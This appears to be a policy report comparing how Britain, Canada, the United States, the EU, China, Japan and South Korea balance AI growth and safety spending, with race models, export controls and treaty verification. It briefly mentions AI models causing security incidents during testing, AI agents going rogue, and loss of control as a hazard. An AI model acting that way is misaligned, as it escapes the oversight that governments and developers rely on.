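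*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe does not deter countries from racing, because each side suffers it no matter who causes it. The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose joining the race raises a country's chance of winning a prize by 50 percentage points. If joining also raises the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 20 percent, the country should stay out when the harm from a catastrophe would be more than ten times the value of the prize. If the risk is 15 percent either way, no amount of harm would justify staying out.

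The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues covers firms, but countries may face similar incentives. In the model, extra resources always bring human-level AI sooner. They may also make it safer when there are few competitors, because each developer can do more safety work, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too.

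Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that rivals slow down only partially. In Gan's scenario, a common limit on research would lengthen the race between three laboratories from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. But that calculation leaves out other countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a foreign follower overtakes laboratories bound by such a limit after about 14 months.

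### The argument for dropping safety rules

The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, says a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This argument concerns safety as well as commerce. If AI speeds up both research and the economy, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. A safety rule that gave such a lead to a careless or hostile government could make the world more dangerous. RAND has modelled when a temporary lead becomes durable, and warns against overreacting to passing leads and missing the ones that last.

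Gilad Abiri's 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that deregulation falsely promises a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gets only a brief advantage. Unregulated models can also help enemies spread propaganda and help terrorists make biological weapons.

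The point about security is persuasive for misuse, because an attacker can use an American model against Americans. The claim about innovation is weaker, since Europe's privacy law did deter some investment and products. A country with a short lead has little to gain from deregulation, but it also has little time for a slowdown.

Much targeted policy doesn't reduce a country's lead over its rivals. DNA screening doesn't slow AI training, and a 30-day review delays customers more than researchers. The objection that safety measures let rivals catch up applies mainly to pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development, and even then a country can choose to give up some of its lead for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's view that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

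A leading country may be able to pause for longer than its lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely. The follower slows down because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The next table compares several policies for the leader while the follower develops AI at full speed. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe, and the last column assumes that it can't.

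| Leader's policy | Chance of global catastrophe | If the follower's AI stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| More compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

Taking compute from customers is the clearest example of a mixed policy that still works in a race, because it reduces the risk without shortening the leader's lead. The monthly cap and the rule on older models make the leader's own laboratories safer but raise the global risk, because they slow the leader late, when AI is already very dangerous and the follower can catch up. The results in the last column are much less encouraging, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

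Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government that plans to get ahead first can postpone slowing down forever. It could instead commit to a figure in advance. If it were six months ahead and wanted to stay at least three months ahead, it could give up three months of its lead to slow down.

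### Measures that work alone and measures that leak

| Measure | Who benefits | What happens if rivals do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs and better-prepared hospitals | Mainly the country itself | Nearly all of the protection remains |
| Vaccines and early warning of outbreaks | The country itself, and others if it shares them | Most of the protection remains |
| DNA screening | Everyone | Attackers can look for careless suppliers abroad |
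| Limits on what models answer or who can use them | Everyone | Protection fades once an equal open model appears |
| Control of frontier models | Everyone | Only the danger from domestic laboratories falls |

A government that expects no cooperation should therefore spend more of its safety money on defences at home. Controlling domestic models is still useful. When both countries race in Gan's scenario, the leading country's own AI accounts for 67 percentage points of the 80 percent risk and the follower's for 13, as long as the first to finish can end the danger from the other.

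### How long a national limit on models lasts

How long an American limit on a dangerous ability works depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between the public release of an open model's weights and that of the first closed model with an equal score on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released in those 29 days.

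| What the estimate covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, at release | 64 days |
| Kimi K3, from China, at release | 95 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, at release | 175 days |
| Average since January 2026, by Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, by Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Benchmarks with public data | 4 to 6 months |
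| Benchmarks with private data | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI bases its estimate on its own index of ability. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks. Private tests may be more reliable, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

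Planners can reasonably assume a lag of three to four months in general ability. The eight months that Fist and colleagues estimated now looks optimistic, and the shorter lag leaves defenders half the time, or less, to repair their software. Officials could gain perhaps two more months by learning of a model when its developer first uses it internally.

The lag also varies between hazards. Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than on popular benchmarks, so a limit on hacking might last longer than these averages suggest. Hardware requirements add some delay for poorly funded attackers. Tom's Hardware reports that K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight advanced data-centre chips, although an attacker could rent them.

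Strict limits can also drive customers to foreign models. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that unpredictable American rules on access to top models have encouraged people to adopt Chinese ones, which are also cheaper. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the Chinese share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. It adds that when Hugging Face was under cyberattack, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so the company defended itself with a Chinese open model.

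In July the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. A ban would stop law-abiding firms from using the models, but criminals could still download them.

### Export controls on chips

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to a rival could serve both the growth and safety goals of a mixed policy. They preserve the country's advantage in compute and delay the rival in matching the country's most dangerous models. They also apply to physical goods, unlike the June order that used export law to withdraw Anthropic's models.

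Gan estimates how much time such measures could gain. Without them, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends this to 13.3 months, while halving the speed at which it absorbs the leader's ideas extends it to 14.9. If the leader spends all the extra time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second. Protecting secrets has the larger effect because Gan assumes that the follower mostly copies. The model does not include the costs of either measure.

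Chinese developers have got round the controls by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, which let them use restricted chips without importing them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls this practice "an open secret". After a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, the Commerce Department tightened its rules. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, then reportedly postponed releases, and data centres in the region had spare capacity. This suggests that the loophole mattered and that closing it had some effect.

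The article predicts that the Chinese lag of three to six months will grow to as much as nine months, partly because of better defences against distillation, so chip controls would explain only part of the increase. Raschka's figures don't show a wider gap yet, though Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the tighter rules took effect.

Controls may also weaken with time, because every new restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to build their own supply of chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, though these are still far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running models.

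Controls can increase enmity as well as the lead. If they raise the lead in the race model from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.44 and the race becomes more dangerous.

### The smallest agreement that would help

A mixed policy needs international cooperation only where other countries can undermine national measures, so it doesn't require a general treaty on AI. It needs DNA screening that includes China's suppliers, and tests for dangerous abilities before anyone releases the strongest open models. If governments want a long slowdown, they also need matching limits on frontier development.

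Inspectors could check DNA suppliers by placing test orders. A rule on open models would also be fairly easy to monitor, because anyone can download a released model and test it. Secret AI development is much harder to detect. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities.

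*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritised verifying AI agreements could have minimal checks within months and more robust ones in a few years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the START treaty on nuclear weapons as the nearest precedent. But inspectors may need access to code and data centres, which rival countries will not want to expose. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that special hardware could reduce this problem by automatically reporting unauthorised code. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes doubts that traditional arms control suits human-level AI at all.

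The two sides also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this misses everything a model learns later. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar scores, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them.

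Gan calculates how long a verified pause could last. In the example, a pause that both countries honour is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With *p* as the chance of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

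This requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. The leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up, which would take 12 months if the secret programme began at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would need 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive and expensive, until it costs as much as the countries gain from the agreement.

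| Version of the agreement | Last month in which both countries would still accept it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The other country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both also do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

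The payoffs are invented, so the dates are useful only for comparison. The comparison suggests that chip controls could help an agreement last, if the follower were still willing to sign one.

A joint 12-month pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. A joint 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7 percent, but the main example cannot last that long. Both joint-pause figures again assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

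Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because with a 32 percent chance of discovery, 68 percent of secret attempts would succeed. Cutting that share to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than three times what either country gains.

How long the arrangement lasts depends as much on how fast compute grows as on the inspections. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the arrangement in the main example would last only 10.9 months. A joint limit on new chips should extend it, but would also hold back the data centres that acceleration policy pays for.

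## How national portfolios divide money and rules

Rival countries may never agree on limits to AI, so each government acts mostly through its own budget and laws. Britain put well over half of its autumn 2026 AI package into safety, while Canada's national strategy sets aside about 2 percent for its safety institute. The European Union and China rely more on binding rules, and the United States has debated for over a year whether its states may regulate AI developers.

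| | What it accelerates | Main hazards it names | Binding rules | Who connects the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Chips, public compute, British AI firms, adoption | Pathogens, cyberattacks, rogue AI agents | No general AI law | The Treasury and the AI minister |
| Canada | Adoption, compute, Canadian AI firms | Loss of privacy, deepfakes, harm to children, fraud | No general AI law | The AI minister |
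| United States | Data centres, open models, adoption | Cyberattacks, pathogens, unpredictable models | State laws, but no general federal one | Several White House offices and the Commerce Department |
| European Union | Very large computing centres, adoption | Systemic risks from the largest models; unfair or unsafe uses | The AI Act | The European Commission |
| China | Use of AI across the economy | Forbidden content, deception, threats to security | Registration, content and labelling rules | The State Council, above separate agencies |
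| Japan | Research and adoption | Crime, leaks of personal data | A duty to cooperate, without fines | A headquarters led by the prime minister |
| South Korea | Data centres, training data, small firms | Risky uses and the largest models | One AI law with small fines | A presidential committee and the science ministry |

### Britain pays for testing and defence

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the British package on October 24, 2026, two days after flaws in PHP had forced governments and companies to take websites offline. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four lines aimed at particular hazards:

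- £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which tests models and develops technical standards
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British security innovators

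These safety measures add up to £415 million, about two-thirds of the combined safety and growth funding. Growth spending came to about £206 million, including £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and £60 million for government contracts to develop new AI products. By the Budget four days later, ministers had added more growth spending. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK put the final total at more than £700 million, which lowers the safety share to about 59 percent.

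The package makes British policy look more cautious than it is, because most of the growth money came earlier. The 2025 spending review promised over £2 billion for AI, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*. A later hardware plan was worth £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national supercomputer, as Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* reports. The package, the spending review and the hardware plan total about £3.8 billion, of which £655 million, or 17 percent, is for safety. If the hardware plan repeats money from the spending review, the safety share could be as high as 24 percent.

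Headlines can also exaggerate growth spending on AI. In March 2026 ministers announced a "record" £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies, according to Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*. But Government Technology's *UK aims to win AI adoption race* reports that £2 billion of it was for quantum technology.

OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of the £300 million that ministers advertise for the Biosecurity Lab. They will provide it as model credits, which are prepaid rights to use their models, rather than as cash. Supplying credits can cost a company less than their list price if it has spare computing power.

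The same government tests these two companies' models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the AI Security Institute examines the most powerful models before release, and that both companies' models had recently caused security incidents during testing. The credits go to the lab rather than the testers, but a minister who wanted to publish a damaging test result might still worry about losing two-thirds of the lab's resources. A contract guaranteeing the credits for several years, whatever the institute found, would remove most of that pressure.

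Britain also has an unusual budget line for loss of control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Another £154 million for cyber defences may overlap with the Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding it to the total could count some money twice.

techUK complains that none of the £128 million for local growth and adoption helps firms with the upfront cost of AI, which firms of all sizes name as a leading obstacle. techUK represents companies that would gain from such help. Still, £30 million for partnerships in three Yorkshire regions is unlikely to change national adoption much, so this part of the package may deliver less growth than its title suggests.

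The government also plans a Data Centre Covenant, a set of tests it will expect strategic data centres to meet. The Budget mentions the centres' contribution to communities and to Britain's economic interests. If ministers added protection against model theft, the covenant could become a form of conditional support.

### Canada bets on adoption

Canada published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. Only 12 percent of businesses use AI to produce goods or services, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which aims to raise that share to 60 percent by 2034. The strategy attributes the low uptake to low trust and a lack of training. In one international study of 47 countries, Canada ranked 42nd for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy.

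Canada's AI strategy contains about C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). According to VIATEC, a technology association in British Columbia, C$700 million will give smaller firms access to compute, C$500 million will help AI companies grow, and C$200 million will pay for projects, beginning with health. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, which is 2.2 percent of the total, or C$10 million a year if spread evenly over the strategy's five years. Wong (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, objects that the parts about protecting and empowering Canadians appear to be the least well funded.

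The institute will spend the money on technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s AI For All Strategy* (2026). Protection otherwise depends mostly on privacy and online safety laws. The government has no plans for AI-specific regulation, and an earlier AI bill is unlikely to return.

In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), Geist argues that spending money is easy and that the Canadian government has put off many of the hard policy choices. Bill C-36, a privacy bill that followed on June 15, would allow significant fines (Mondaq, *A Framework Without A Rulebook*, 2026). But Geist objects in a June 2026 post that the bill would take enforcement against companies away from an officer who answers to Parliament. If the new enforcer is less independent, Canada will have weakened one of the few rules that its AI strategy relies on.

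Canada's small safety budget is defensible. The country mainly wants its businesses to use existing AI, which adds less danger than developing more capable models. It also has only one developer of large general models, so it needs fewer testers than the United States. These reasons are weaker for cyberattacks, because a fivefold increase in the share of businesses using AI would give attackers many more systems to target.

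The Canadian government wants a "Canadian Trusted AI Certification" to increase trust in AI, but it's unclear whether any legislation will support it. If certification begins before there is a demanding test, Canadians could trust AI more without the AI becoming safer.

### The American plan has no overall budget

The 2025 AI Action Plan assigns tasks to federal agencies without a combined budget, so nobody can calculate what share of the money goes to safety. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. To promote growth, agencies look for regulations to repeal, help researchers get compute, open scientific datasets and encourage companies to adopt AI. The plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from the technology.

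On safety, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Officials must also meet researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about testing models. The plan's summary also includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and national-security assessments. Order 14409 later set deadlines for the cybersecurity work.

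Some of these aims conflict. The plan calls for a "supportive environment" for open models because start-ups and researchers can adapt them freely. Attackers can adapt them too, but the plan lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights.

The plan would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but would not interfere with "prudent laws". Within five months, the White House was trying to override state laws much more directly.

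### Preemption as a bargain

*Preemption* means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

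An executive order can't repeal a state law, and much of this one stalled. The task force began work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department still hadn't finished its list of objectionable laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The order may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law in May with a weaker one based on notices, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued but before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that Colorado removed important safety and testing requirements.

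The White House sent Congress a four-page framework on March 20, 2026. Its principles focus on children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, according to WTOP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). These issues worry voters in both parties but have little to do with pathogens or loss of control.

Under the White House framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go. They could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when others use their models unlawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Without such penalties, developers would pay for less of the harm done with their models and so have less reason to install safeguards.

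A more balanced offer came on June 4 in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but would still let them regulate how people use it. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under California's law.

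The draft would also authorise $300 million over three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. This would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. Britain has promised its own institute £360 million in two announcements, though not necessarily over the same years.

The audits and the limits on states would expire together unless Congress renewed them. Both sides would then lose something, which should make them more willing to negotiate a renewal. But if talks failed, the federal duties would end before many states had written laws to replace them.

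Whether the bargain improves safety depends on what states would have done with their three years. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. State laws would remove 10 percent of a hazard in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third, as legislators learn from one another. A federal law would remove 25 percent every year.

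| Arrangement | Average reduction if the hazard stays level | Average reduction if the hazard doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 23% | 30% |
| Federal law replaces state laws | 25% | 25% |
| Federal law sets a minimum and states may go further | 30% | 34% |

The federal law is slightly better if the hazard stays level, but worse if the hazard grows quickly, because most of the danger then comes in the third year, when state laws would be strongest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, complaining that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which makes sense if the hazard grows quickly. If states would never have gone beyond 10 percent, the federal law would be clearly better in both columns.

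Industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, told the same panel that state laws conflict. Some, for example, require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. That is a real problem, but the draft wouldn't resolve it, because it leaves most rules on privacy and on how people use AI to the states. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft would override California's requirement to summarise training data and part of its law on labelling AI content.

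Schruers's group also estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Without that assumption, the estimate falls to about $39 billion.

Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on July 23 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan proposed *floor preemption* instead, which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

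A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is safer but gives companies less in return for accepting audits. It could still reduce the number of different rules if the federal standard were so strong that few states wanted to go further. Somebody would also have to decide whether state or federal law protects people better when, for example, a state requires companies to report incidents within a day but never requires an audit.

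By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors. Trump can veto any bill, so the outcome is uncertain.

The election also showed that growth policy can lose support for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Six days later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from the cost of powering data centres. A government may find it hard to keep building data centres unless it protects household electricity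 bills, even though doing so does not address hazards such as engineered viruses.

### How Europe and China changed their mix

The European Union promotes AI through investment and regulates it through the AI Act. Its InvestAI initiative, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. Of this, €20 billion is for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. Under the Act, companies pay most of the cost of safety, so little of that cost appears in public budgets.

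In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but kept those for the largest models. This makes the EU's portfolio more focused on catastrophic risks, because the rules now fall mainly on a few frontier developers instead of thousands of smaller companies. It also means that people who face unfair automated decisions have to wait longer for protection.

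China has both promoted AI and regulated it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. China's legislature left a comprehensive AI law out of its 2025 work plan, although the government had listed one in earlier years.

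A single article of China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to supporting AI research, training data and compute and to monitoring risks and improving safety supervision. Official guidance from September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it isn't binding. The binding rules still concentrate on what AI services show to the public, so a model that complies with all of them could still help somebody attack a network.

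### One law for both aims

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law makes the prime minister head of an AI headquarters that includes the whole cabinet, and it requires a national plan for research, adoption and risk. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but they can't impose fines under this law. It therefore places very little burden on developers and relies on their willingness to follow the advice.

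South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes data centres, training data and small companies. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage risks in areas such as health care and lending, and to assess the safety of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

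Putting both aims in one law forces the same officials to consider them together, but it doesn't make the two equally strong. Korean companies can receive support immediately, while the penalties come later and are too small to worry a large developer.

### What the safety shares show

Only Britain and Canada have published figures that allow a rough comparison of the *safety share*, the part of announced AI spending that goes to measures against specific hazards.

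| Budget | Total | Safety spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, package of October 24, 2026 | £621 million | £415 million | 67% |
| Britain, final autumn package | About £700 million | £415 million | 59% |
| Britain, with the 2025 review and the hardware plan | About £3.8 billion | £655 million | 17% |
| The same, counting only the AI Security Institute | About £3.8 billion | £360 million | 9% |
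| Canada, 2026 strategy, counting only the safety institute | C$2.3 billion | C$50 million | 2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both count only the institute that tests models. By that measure, Britain's share is about four times Canada's. The 59 percent share in the final autumn package is nearly 30 times Canada's, but this compares one safety-heavy package with Canada's whole national strategy.

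Even a carefully calculated share of spending leaves out policies that speed up AI development at little cost to the government. The British government is giving each AI Growth Zone £5 million for adoption and skills, while companies plan to invest £10 billion in the South Wales zone, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. A budget records only the £5 million. Faster permits, looser rules and government loans can also speed up AI development without being counted as AI spending.

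The safety share of public spending also leaves out the effect of safety rules, because companies pay to comply with them. If the EU spent nothing on model testing but required developers to spend €500 million on it, its public safety share would be zero. Officials also have some freedom to decide what counts as safety spending. The £25 million fund in Britain's Cyber Shield both strengthens defences and helps British security firms grow. If ministers counted the £200 million in model credits as safety spending, the safety share of the final autumn package would rise from 59 to 68 percent with no extra public money.

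A budget share also doesn't measure whether the spending works. Spending £20 million on people to fix vulnerabilities might protect more hospitals than spending £70 million on finding them, which could make the repair backlog worse.

### Who would notice a conflict

A government can balance its spending on AI growth and safety and still adopt policies that work against each other. American export controls, for example, are meant to slow China's progress in AI, but in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments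 to China.

The public learned the details from a newspaper investigation and from records that a congressman released. Commerce handles export licences and includes CAISI, but putting both halves of a policy in one department doesn't guarantee that anyone compares them. The Action Plan requires officials to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder AI, which gives them a way to find safety rules that hold back growth. CAISI can find dangerous abilities in a model, but its results don't automatically affect permits, subsidies or export licences.

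In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. The caucus may help connect funding and rules, although it cannot change policy by itself.

Britain is better at measuring the effects of its portfolio. The AI Security Institute can show whether models are becoming more dangerous, the Agentic Security Unit can investigate incidents, and the AI Economics Institute studies productivity and jobs. The government hasn't announced a rule that would change spending elsewhere when one of these bodies finds a bad result. Such a rule could require a report from the Security Institute before the Sovereign AI Fund invests in a developer of powerful models.

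Canada's safety institute could do similar work. The government has promised that the institute's model evaluations will be transparent (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). With about C$10 million a year in new money, the institute would have to choose carefully what to test. It would probably learn more by examining the systems that Canadian hospitals and banks buy than by repeating British tests of frontier models.

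The EU has the clearest link between evidence and action, because the Commission can investigate a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. So far, though, the EU's main adjustment has been to postpone safety duties, based on evidence that companies lacked technical standards. The Commission also promotes European AI, so it has an interest in the success of some of the companies it supervises.

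Chinese regulators can hold back a service until it satisfies them, but outsiders can't tell whether they have ever done this in response to a growth programme making AI more dangerous. Japan's AI headquarters brings the relevant ministers together, and South Korea must renew its national AI plan every three years. Both arrangements give officials a chance to look for conflicts between growth policy and safety measures. Three years is a long gap, though, because models' hacking ability may double every five months, or about seven times between plans.
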